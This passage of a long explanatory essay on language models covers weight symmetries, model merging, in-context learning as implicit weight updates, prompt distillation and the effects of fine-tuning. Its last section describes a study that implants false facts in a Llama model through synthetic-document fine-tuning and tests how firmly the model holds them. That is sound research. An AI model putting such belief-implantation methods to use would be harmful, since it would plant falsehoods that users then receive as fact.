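The two models' weights can still differ after training. As the step size shrinks towards 0, training changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ at the same rate, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. Zhao and colleagues call such quantities conserved. A model that starts at (1, 1) reaches the target at about (1.41, 1.41), and one that starts at (2, 0.5) reaches it at about (2.15, 0.93). The models then compute the same function again, but they would still respond differently to further training.

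The weights can also affect how much a lesson about one question changes the model's answers to others. Suppose the model has a second output $ac$, which shares the weight $a$ with the first. If the weights start at $a = b = c = 1$, the lesson about the first output raises that output to 1.21 and the second from 1 to 1.1. If they start at $a = 2$ and $b = c = 0.5$, the same lesson raises the first output more, to 1.435, but the second less, to 1.025.

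### Why reordering does not affect learning

Reordered copies of a network don't differ in this way. The training rule updates every weight by the same formula, so swapping two hidden units also swaps their gradients. In the two-weight model, starting from (0.5, 2) leads to (0.7, 2.05), and the output is again 1.435.

The general reason is that, if $g$ is a linear symmetry, the gradients at the two settings have the relation

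$$\nabla \mathrm{loss}(g\theta) = (g^{-1})^\top\, \nabla \mathrm{loss}(\theta).$$

For a permutation, $(g^{-1})^\top$ is $g$ itself. Therefore

$$g\theta - \eta\nabla\mathrm{loss}(g\theta) = g\,\bigl(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathrm{loss}(\theta)\bigr).$$

Training the reordered network gives the same result as training the original and then reordering it, so the two still compute the same function after any number of steps on the same data. For a rescaling, $(g^{-1})^\top$ differs from $g$. Doubling $a$ halves its gradient, but the equation would require the gradient to double.

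The equation also holds for rotations, such as when a head's values are rotated and its output matrix reverses the rotation. But it describes plain gradient descent, and developers usually train transformers with methods such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step separately. Reordering still makes no difference under Adam, but rotating generally does, because it mixes weights whose steps Adam adjusts separately.

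Some researchers use these differences to speed up training. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues described a method called symmetry teleportation, which moves the weights to another setting with the same loss but a larger gradient and then continues training from there. In the two-weight model, this would mean jumping from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) before taking a step. The jump needs a limit, as the row for (10, 0.1) shows. Researchers later chose the new setting for its curvature and found that the trained models did better on new data.

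Other researchers want the choice of setting to make no difference. Zhao and colleagues describe training rules that are unaffected by rescaling, for example because they use products of weights along each path through a network. In the two-weight model, a rule that adjusted the product $ab$ would move it from 1 to 1.1, whatever $a$ and $b$ were. A disposition to learn is therefore a property of the weights together with a training rule, and two models can differ in how they learn under one rule but not under another.

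### Whether a disposition to learn is part of a belief

The models at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have different dispositions, but whether a dispositionalist should conclude that they have different beliefs depends on which dispositions matter for belief. Two versions of a language model with the same table respond identically to everything a user types, including evidence that one of their answers is wrong. They differ only in how they would change with further training. People who share an opinion can also differ in how quickly they learn, and we don't usually take this to show that their opinions differ.

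The two models seem to differ more in how fast they learn than in how firmly they hold their answers. A firm opinion resists contrary evidence more than it resists agreement, but the model at (2, 0.5) moves further than the model at (1, 1) in either direction. If the target is 0 instead of 2, one step lowers its output to 0.585, while the output of the model at (1, 1) falls only to 0.81.

It is harder to set aside differences in how a lesson carries over to other questions. Schwitzgebel's stereotype for a belief includes a readiness to draw conclusions from it, so two models that change different answers after the same lesson might seem to connect their beliefs differently. But within a conversation they draw exactly the same conclusions, so the difference seems to concern beliefs they would acquire rather than ones they already have.

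The answer also depends on what we count as part of the machine. Under description B, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are duplicates that a procedure like Malicki's would merge. Under description C, the training rule is part of the machine and lessons are among its inputs. An observer could then tell the two states apart by giving both the same lesson and comparing their answers afterward, so a functionalist who accepts C can count them as different states. Reordered copies are still duplicates under C.

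### How closely separately trained models match

Engineers can deliberately make two versions of a network that compute the same function. To study whether separate training runs also produce such versions, researchers average the weights of two models that started from different random numbers. A ReLU network with two hidden units shows why averaging can fail. Suppose one network has keys (1, −1) and values (1, −1), so that it outputs $x$ for every input $x$. Another has the same units in the opposite order, with keys (−1, 1) and values (−1, 1), and also outputs $x$. The weights of their average are all zero, so it always outputs 0.

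If such mismatches were the only difference between two models, undoing them before averaging would solve the problem. Researchers use the loss barrier to measure what is left after undoing them. They find the highest loss on the straight line between the two models' weights and subtract the average loss of the two models. A barrier near 0 means the models are linearly mode connected, so every mixture of their weights along that line works about as well as the models themselves.

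Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models on the same collection of books, as well as small transformers that classify images. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) tested larger public models, including several Pythia language models. Both teams compared plain averaging with averaging after aligning the models in one of two ways. Weight matching searches for the reorderings and rotations that bring the two sets of weights closest together. Learned matching then adjusts the function-preserving matrices to lower the loss of the averaged model.

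| Models | Barrier with plain averaging | After weight matching | After the best learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 6.28 means that the worst mixture typically gives the right token about 1/530 of the probability that the original models give it. With a barrier of 0.18, the probability is about a sixth lower than the original models'. So most of the apparent distance between the Pythia models came from function-preserving differences. Matching the value and output matrices mattered most. For the 160-million-weight models, leaving them out of the learned matching doubled the barrier to 0.37, while leaving out the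 query-key matrices didn't change it.

Size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Li and Shen found that the barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was clearly higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size. They suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training may explain the difference, but they don't identify the cause.

A low barrier doesn't show that two models have the same machine table. It measures average loss over a body of text, and two models with nearly equal losses can still give different answers about who runs a particular company. Even the image classifiers with a barrier of 0.00 may have labeled some pictures differently. Exact symmetric copies would have a barrier of 0 after perfect alignment, but models that are not copies can also have a barrier of 0.

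The results are more informative about internal organisation. Averaging combines each hidden unit in one model with the corresponding unit in the other, so it should work well only if the paired units compute similar things. The low barriers are therefore some evidence that separately trained models can arrive at similar internals in different coordinates. The evidence would be stronger if weight matching alone had been enough for the Pythia models. Learned matching adjusts many matrix entries to make the mixtures work, so it may partly find a convenient path between two models instead of an existing correspondence.

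## How far context can act like a change of weights

Engineers can change a network's weights without affecting its answers by reordering its hidden units. A user can also get different answers from the same weights by changing the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a dozen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review without a label. A good model will often label the new review correctly, even if it does badly at the task without the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Developers could get a similar improvement by fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on the same twelve reviews.

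Prompting a model and changing its weights can have similar results, so researchers have asked whether a context affects a model in the same way as a change of weights would. If it does, frozen weights are less like a fixed machine table than they seem, and a fact mentioned in the prompt may count as a belief as much as a fact learned in training does.

### Attention as a step of training

The earliest precise answers concerned very simple networks. Suppose a model has to learn a rule of the form $y = wx$ from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its only weight, $w$, starts at 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, then

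$$L(w) = \tfrac12\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right],$$

and its gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4)$, or −10. One training step of size 0.2 moves $w$ to 2. For $x = 3$, the trained model predicts 6.

Attention can give the same answer without any training. Let each example's $x$ be its key and its $y$ be its value, and let the new $x$ be the query. Ordinary attention turns the products of query and keys into shares that add up to 1. Linear attention skips this and multiplies each value by its product directly. With a constant factor of 0.2, the output is

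$$0.2\,\left[(3\cdot 1)\cdot 2 + (3\cdot 2)\cdot 4\right] = 0.2\,(6 + 24) = 6.$$

Both calculations multiply and add the same numbers, but in a different order. Training first combines the examples into a new weight and then multiplies that weight by 3. Attention multiplies each example by 3 and then adds the results, so it never computes a new value of $w$. With these keys and this query, ordinary attention would give about 3.9 instead of 6, because its output is a weighted average of the values 2 and 4.

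In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this equality. They constructed weights that give one layer of linear attention the same effect as one step of gradient descent when the examples are vectors. Their loss is an average over the $N$ examples, so the constant factor is the step size divided by $N$. The factor of 0.2 above corresponds to a step size of 0.4 with two examples.

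They also pointed out that one can describe a training step as a change to the data. The error after a step is

$$(W + \Delta W)x - y = Wx - (y - \Delta W x).$$

One can therefore keep the old weights and subtract $\Delta W x$ from each target. In the example, $\Delta W$ is 2, so the targets 2 and 4 both become 0, which is what the old weight of 0 predicts. The attention layer carries out the step this way: it changes the activations that represent the targets and leaves the weights unchanged.

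To find out whether training would produce such a layer, the researchers trained small linear-attention networks on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. A trained one-layer network made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Its weights also matched the constructed ones, after a correction for rescalings that leave the function unchanged. Networks with several layers learned to do better than plain gradient descent.

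Akyürek and colleagues published a similar result at about the same time, with a more complicated construction that uses several layers for each step. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues found only their smaller models behaved like gradient descent. The larger ones behaved more like ordinary least squares, which calculates the best-fitting rule directly. So even for simple regression, the learning method that best describes a network may depend on its size.

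### From regression to language

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models that nobody had trained on regression problems. They started from an approximation that treats ordinary attention as linear. If the examples in a prompt contribute keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the output for a query vector $q$ is

$$W_0\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)q.$$

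Here $W_0$ summarises the text of the question itself. The examples have the same effect as adding a matrix to $W_0$, so Dai and colleagues described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

However, the network computes $W_0$ from the keys and values of the question's own text, so $W_0$ is different for every question and isn't one of the matrices in the weights file. The equation therefore shows that the examples change a matrix that plays the role of weights within a single calculation but is made of activations.

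Dai and colleagues also compared implicit and real fine-tuning in two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They used six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, with up to 32 examples per task. To fine-tune the models, they trained only the matrices that produce keys and values, and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt. The accuracies, averaged over the six tasks, were as follows.

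| Model | No examples | Fine-tuned on the examples | Examples in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 1.3B | 55.4% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT 2.7B | 54.4% | 67.5% | 76.5% |

With examples in context, the models also correctly answered 86 and 89 per cent of the questions whose answers fine-tuning had corrected. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that answers three quarters of all questions correctly would get many of these right anyway. Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods changed the output of each attention layer. The average similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Random changes gave a similarity of about 0.

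### Doubts about real language models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found two problems with this evidence. One was that Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before measuring how it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $(1, 0, 0)$. One method adds $(0, \sqrt3, 0)$ and the other adds $(0, 0, \sqrt3)$, so the two changes are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. Both new vectors have length 2. After scaling, the changes are

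$$\left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

and their similarity is 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 1.3-billion-weight model without scaling, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The other problem was the lack of a suitable comparison. Deutch and colleagues ran the same test on a network with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in its context. Its average similarity over five tasks was about 0.09, the same as the trained model's. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher on average (0.22 against 0.15), but not on every task. So most of the similarity on the first measure seems to come from the architecture rather than from learning.

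Deutch and colleagues also noticed that information travels differently when a model reads a prompt than when it is trained. When a model reads a prompt, its fifth layer's output can depend only on that layer and the four before it. When a developer trains the model, the change to the fifth layer's weights also depends on what all the later layers do with its output. They tried a form of training that removes this dependence by making each layer predict the next token by itself. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second. These scores are still low, but they don't rule out a looser correspondence.

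Shen and colleagues objected that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples. Order makes no difference in the calculation with linear attention, where 6 + 24 equals 24 + 6, or in gradient descent that uses all the examples at once. But LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, gave different probabilities when the researchers put eight examples in ten different orders. Training on one example at a time, as in the test by Dai and colleagues, does depend on order, but the researchers found the effect was much smaller than in in-context learning.

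They also doubted that real models have weights like those in the theoretical constructions. When a third example is added to the prompt, the constant factor in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.13, and nobody had explained how a network with fixed weights would make that adjustment. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The point about zeros is less convincing than the one about the factor, because a change of coordinates can fill in many of the zeros without altering what a network computes.

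Their most direct evidence came from training LLaMA-7B on the same examples it had seen in context. They trained either the whole model or just the value matrix of one layer, where earlier work suggested the implicit learning might happen. They then compared each version's ten most probable tokens. The trained models' lists overlapped less with the lists from in-context learning than two in-context lists did with each other when only the order of the examples differed.

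Fine-tuning also needed far more examples than in-context learning. When sorting news stories by topic, the fine-tuned model was right 42 per cent of the time after training on eight examples and 69 per cent after 512. The researchers say in-context learning achieves comparable accuracy to the 512-example model with only a few examples. They suggest that examples in a prompt may mainly help a model recognise a task it can already do.

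These results make it unlikely that reading examples has the same effect on a real language model as ordinary training on them. They don't rule out that some other change of weights would have the same effect as reading them. Shen and colleagues accept that they could test only a few of the possible sub-networks, and that a claim restricted to certain tasks might still be true.

### An exact equivalence

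In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google (2025) proved that, apart from a few degenerate cases, some change to a transformer layer's feed-forward weights can always make up for missing context. The layer's attention part passes its output to the feed-forward part, and the context can affect the feed-forward part only through this output. If the weight change makes up for the difference in that output when the context is removed, the layer produces the same result.

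Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first feed-forward matrix. We need a change $\Delta W$ such that

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C.$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Like a ROME edit, it has rank one. It exists whenever $a$ is not zero.

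For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose the attention output is $(1, 0)$ without the context and $(1, 1)$ with it. The difference is $(0, 1)$, and the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

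The changed matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, so the rest of the feed-forward part receives the same numbers it would have received with the context present.

Now suppose another query has an attention output of $(0, 1)$ without the context. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $(0, 1)$ gives $(0, 0)$, so the change does nothing for this query. If the context would have moved its output to $(0, 2)$, the network needs a different change:

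$$\Delta W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In general, the update for one query has no effect on any query whose attention output is at right angles to the first one's.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward part and goes straight into the layer's running total. Changing $W$ doesn't affect this second route, so Dherin and colleagues also add the difference $a_C - a$ to the constant term at the end of the feed-forward part. By making both changes in each layer in turn, they can get the whole network to give the same output without the context as the original network gives with it. They checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the outputs differed by about a millionth.

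This doesn't require linear attention or a prompt made of examples. The objection about order doesn't apply either, because if reordering the context changes the attention output, it also changes the update.

### Extensions to current models

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to a more realistic arrangement of the parts within a layer. Each position generally needs its own weight update.

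Many recent models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have no constant term at the end of the feed-forward part, so the second correction has to go somewhere else. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) showed that in a Gemma-style layer it can go into a vector of trained numbers that rescales the layer's output, and in a Llama-style layer it can be a rank-one change to the last feed-forward matrix. In both designs, each of the two matrices at the start of the feed-forward part also gets its own rank-one change. The researchers proved that no exact update exists for a layer that fixes the length of its output and has no such rescaling vector, but they know of no real model built that way.

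They tested the method on Gemma 3 and on another open model, Falcon, but gave only a proof for Llama. In one test the prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, written as a slightly annoyed robot. The original Gemma model received the prompt, while the modified one had only altered weights. With 32-bit numbers, the modified model produced the same token as the original at every step. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that models often run on, the two agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more stable version of the update raised this to 100 per cent.

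The researchers computed new weights for the modified model after each token of its forecast, to stand in for the prompt and everything generated so far. A forecast of thirty tokens would therefore need thirty sets of weights. Goldwaser and colleagues present their result as a way to describe what a context does to each token, not as a practical way to run a model without its prompt.

### What the equivalence shows about machine and state

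On description A, a conversation is one machine that passes through many states, each a context. The equivalence permits another description, in which every step has a different machine, with its own feed-forward weights and only the latest token as input. Both descriptions give the same probabilities, so one can redraw the boundary between machine and state for each input.

This supports the view that no single boundary is built into the system, but it gives no reason to think that a prompt changes anything the model has stored. The right glasses can let someone see as they would with a differently shaped eye, without reshaping the eye. Likewise, a conversation leaves the weights file unchanged. Dherin and colleagues call their updates implicit because the computer never carries them out. It runs the original weights on the full context and gets the same result as a calculation with updated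 weights that it never performs.

The way Goldwaser and colleagues compute the update supports the same point. They first run the original model with the whole prompt and record its activations in each layer. Then they work out which weights would reproduce those activations without the prompt. So they can find the update only after the context has had its effect.

There is also no fact about which weights the context supposedly changed. In the worked example, the matrix

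$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

reproduces the effect on $(1, 0)$ just as well as the smaller one, though it would treat $(0, 1)$ very differently. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would work, and that in theory one could put the entire change into the last layer. They chose to spread it over all the layers because this keeps each change small. When a developer really fine-tunes a model, by contrast, anyone can compare the two files and see which numbers are different.

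The formula also holds for networks with random weights and for networks that read the context with something other than attention, so it doesn't show that a network has learned anything from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues describe the updates for successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of changes fits this description. If a weight goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4, one can pick a loss for each step whose gradient produces that step. They think the interesting part is that each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

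Their better evidence of learning comes from an experiment with a transformer trained on regression problems. They gave it a growing list of examples and compared the implicit updates with those from fine-tuning its feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both lowered the error on new inputs at a similar rate and pointed in much the same direction, so it is plausible that the implicit updates sometimes resemble real learning. But the transformer had been trained on exactly this kind of task, and the results on LLaMA-7B give some reason for caution about extending the conclusion to language.

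Implicit updates are also not good candidates for beliefs. Suppose a user mentions that her train leaves at six, then asks when to set her alarm, whether the shops will be open before she leaves, and how early to book a taxi. A belief about the train would be a common cause of all three answers, but an implicit update can't be, because each token of each answer has its own. The common cause is the sentence in the context and the cached keys and values the network computed from it. If the model has a belief about the train, the basis of that belief includes the sentence.

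### The same fact in the context and in the weights

If a context is equivalent to a rank-one update, it may seem puzzling that, in the tests by Ren and colleagues, editing the weights worked less well than putting the new fact in the prompt. ROME's formula is very similar to the one for implicit updates. Replacing the matrix $C$ in ROME's formula with the identity, and taking $a$ as the key and $Wa_C$ as the desired value, gives exactly the update of Dherin and colleagues. Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its context. But the mathematics alone would lead one to expect the similarity, because both methods use the smallest change that makes a matrix give a chosen output for a chosen input.

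A weight edit is one change that applies to every later input, whereas a context has the effect of a new change for every token. The edit has to cover in advance every question to which the fact might be relevant, while a model with the fact in its context can compute the fact's relevance once the question is in the context too.

A fact stated in the prompt can be easier to use in both directions than one edited into the weights. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome didn't help when a prompt asked about Rome's famous tower without naming it. But if the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a question that mentions Rome can lead the network's attention back to the whole sentence, including the tower's name. The "reversal curse" is a related failure in ordinary training, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot produce it in the other.

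### When examples contradict what a model learned

A prompt can also conflict with what training put into the weights, as when its examples have wrong labels. A learner that relies only on the examples should make worse predictions. In the regression example, swapping the two answers gives (1, 4) and (2, 2). The training step then moves $w$ to $0.2 \times (1\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 2)$, or 1.6, and the prediction for $x = 3$ falls from 6 to 4.8. Linear attention gives the same result.

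Language models don't always react this way. In a 2022 study described by Dherin and colleagues, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones and found only a modest loss of accuracy. Random labels should have made the examples useless if they worked like ordinary training data. The result fits better with the idea that examples mainly indicate which task to do, and the model then relies on what it learned in training. Xie and colleagues made this idea precise by treating the prompt as evidence about which of many familiar tasks the text belongs to.

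But Wei and colleagues later found that this depends on the model's size. Larger models followed switched labels in a prompt, even though the labels went against what they had learned. So a large model can apparently use the examples either to recognise a familiar task or to pick up an unfamiliar rule that conflicts with it.

We cannot use the exact equivalence to predict whether the context or the weights will prevail in such a conflict, or to explain why a user's false statements usually prevailed in Gemma's activations but not in Llama's. The formula reproduces whatever effect the context had, so an implicit update exists whether a model follows the false labels or ignores them. The outcome depends on the trained weights, which determine both the model's original answer and how strongly the attention output responds to a contradiction. This is a reason to distinguish the weights from the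 context when we describe what a model believes.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

Engineers can also actually change a model's weights to imitate the effect of a prompt. In this method, called prompt distillation, they look for one fixed change that makes the model respond without the prompt as the original model does with it. A company might use this for a long system prompt so that the model no longer has to process it in every conversation.

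Because the exact update is different for every query, a fixed change can normally only approximate it. In the earlier example, suppose that the context adds $(0, 1)$ to the attention output of three queries, whose outputs without it are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. A fixed change has the form

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ p & q \end{pmatrix},$$

and it adds $p$, $q$ and $p + q$ to the second number in the three cases. All three should equal 1, which is impossible. If we consider only the first two queries, $p = q = 1$ fits them perfectly but adds 2 for the third. If we minimise the squared error over all three, the best choice is $p = q = 2/3$, which adds 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33. This compromise isn't exactly right for any of the queries, but its largest error is only a third as big.

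Dherin and colleagues use the same method to produce what they call a thought patch. They take a set of sample queries, compute the exact update for each, and find the single matrix that comes closest to reproducing the effects of all the updates. They tested it on a one-layer transformer trained on regression, using between 1 and 100 sample queries. With few samples, the patch worked much better on those samples than on 100 new queries. As the number of samples grew, the gap narrowed, and the patched model's answers came close to those of the original model with the full context.

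Whether a fixed change can be exact depends on where in the model the change is made. According to Dherin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that one cannot convert a context exactly into the attention weights of a standard transformer, then showed that one can do so in a modified design with linear attention and some extra constant terms. In the three-query example, an extra constant term of $(0, 1)$ would also have fitted every query, but only because the context shifts all three outputs by the same amount, and real contexts affect different queries differently.

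Goldwaser and colleagues report that Mazzawi and colleagues combined the updates for separate tokens into reusable patches, which could replace complex prompts while a language model generated several tokens.

When engineers save a patch in the weights file, they change a stored state. The patched model will respond differently in every later conversation, and deleting a prompt won't restore its old answers. On a dispositional account, this could give the model a new standing belief, such as that the company's offices close at five. But a patch fitted only to questions about opening hours might have no effect when a customer asks whether she can collect a parcel at six. The original model with the closing time in its prompt would then have more of the dispositions that go with the belief than the patched model, although only the patched model's would last from one conversation to the next.

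## What fine-tuning changes

Saving a patch in the weights file is a small case of fine-tuning. Companies fine-tune models on a much larger scale, for example to turn a network that only continues text into a chatbot. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on texts that give Lyon as the capital of France, until the model answers "Lyon" when someone asks. What has happened to the model depends on whether we read its weights as its machine table or as its standing beliefs.

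If the weights are the machine's table, the company has replaced one machine with another. The two machines also share no states by the strict standard that Block and Fodor criticised, because training shifts nearly every probability. This happens in the two-token model after the single training step described earlier, on a 0 that followed the context 10.

| State | Probability of 1 before the step | After the step |
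|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 01 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The lesson concerned only one context, but every row moved because all four rows depend on $b$.

If the weights hold standing beliefs, the model is the same subject before and after fine-tuning, but its belief about France has changed. If beliefs are properties of the whole table, fine-tuning removes some of those properties and leaves most in place. For example, after fine-tuning, the two-token model still makes a 1 more likely than a 0 whenever the older token is a 1, although all of its probabilities have changed.

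The strict table reading is correct by its own standard, but it makes no distinction between changing one of a model's answers and replacing its weights with random numbers. To apply the other two readings, we have to find out what has changed and what has stayed the same.

### Gradient steps and low-rank additions

Fine-tuning normally applies the original training rule to new text, in smaller steps. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that these steps are often ten to a thousand times smaller than the average step in the original training.

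Developers can let these steps change every weight, but many use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + c\,BA.$$

Here $c$ is a constant. If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the addition has rank at most $r$. A feed-forward matrix in the small GPT-2 has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million. A rank-32 addition has only 32 × (768 + 3,072) = 122,880 adjustable numbers. Unlike ROME, which edits a single layer, LoRA usually trains additions in many layers.

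An operator can keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file and load them or leave them out. Leaving them out restores the original model exactly, much as deleting a prompt does.

### How far the output moves

Researchers often measure the effect of fine-tuning with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) applies it to the first token of a model's answer. If $p$ is the tuned model's distribution and $p'$ is the original's, the divergence is

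$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p') = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. For the two-token model in state 10, the training step above gives a divergence of about 0.0018. Swapping the original probabilities of tokens 0 and 1 would give about 1.52.

The shifts are usually very uneven. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. On competition mathematics problems, a related measure of the shift was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions with one training recipe and more than 98 per cent with another. *The Imitation Game* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers supplied by others. It found that 78.9 per cent of the tuned model's tokens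 were the original model's top choice, while 5.5 per cent were outside the original's top three.

These figures come from text about particular tasks, so they cover a tiny part of the table. Even there, under the strict reading, any difference counts, including a divergence close to zero. The figures fit the table-property reading better, since a tendency to prefer one token over another can easily survive a small shift.

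The size of the shift may also help predict what a model loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models forgot more of their earlier abilities when their output on the new task had moved further from the original model's. Reinforcement learning moved it less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the shift accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in other models and tasks, which means the shift accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation. The size of the shift alone is therefore an unreliable guide to which properties have survived.

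### Three ways to get a new answer

A model that used to answer "Paris" might now answer "Lyon" for any of three reasons.

- It has a new belief and treats Lyon as the capital in everything it does.
- It has a new rule for using its old belief. For example, it still retrieves "Paris" but has learned to name a different city in the same country.
- There is a new condition on when the old belief shows. For example, the model answers "Lyon" to plain questions but "Paris" when the prompt tells it to be careful.

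Four kinds of test can help to tell these apart.

| Test | New belief | New rule | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied facts, such as where the French parliament meets | Lyon | Paris, where the rule doesn't apply | Depends on the prompt |
| Varied prompts, including requests to doubt the answer | Lyon throughout | Lyon wherever the rule applies | Paris under some prompts |
| Brief retraining on other subjects | Lyon remains | Paris may return | Paris may return |
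| Probes of the activations | Lyon marked as true | Paris still present on the way to the answer | Paris marked as true under some prompts |

No single test is decisive, because a broad enough rule can produce the same behavior as a belief. Suppose the model replaced "Paris" with "Lyon" in every answer, inference and plan that depended on the capital of France. A dispositionalist would say the model now believes Lyon is the capital, but a representationalist would first want to check the model's internals for the old belief.

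### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used several of these tests on 24 false facts. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others were obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a newer method similar to ROME.

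One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether a model used this fact by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned and prompted models usually gave answers that fitted the implanted facts, except the most obviously false ones, but the edited models mostly didn't.

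Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned models usually defended it. In one test, the researchers told a model that its recent training had included something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference, and the fine-tuned models switched sides while reasoning in no more than about 10 per cent of cases.

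The obvious falsehoods were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The old belief seems to show only under certain conditions.

The researchers also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same with facts that were only in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a standing belief from one that depends on the context.

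A stricter test used 60 facts: 20 false and 20 true ones implanted in a smaller Llama model, and 20 that the researchers had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may still believe a fact that the probe identifies. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

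Fine-tuning seems to have produced new beliefs in the plausible facts, judging by tests that used implied facts, varied prompts and internal probes. The evidence is much weaker for facts that contradict much of what the model had already learned.

### What makes an implanted fact spread

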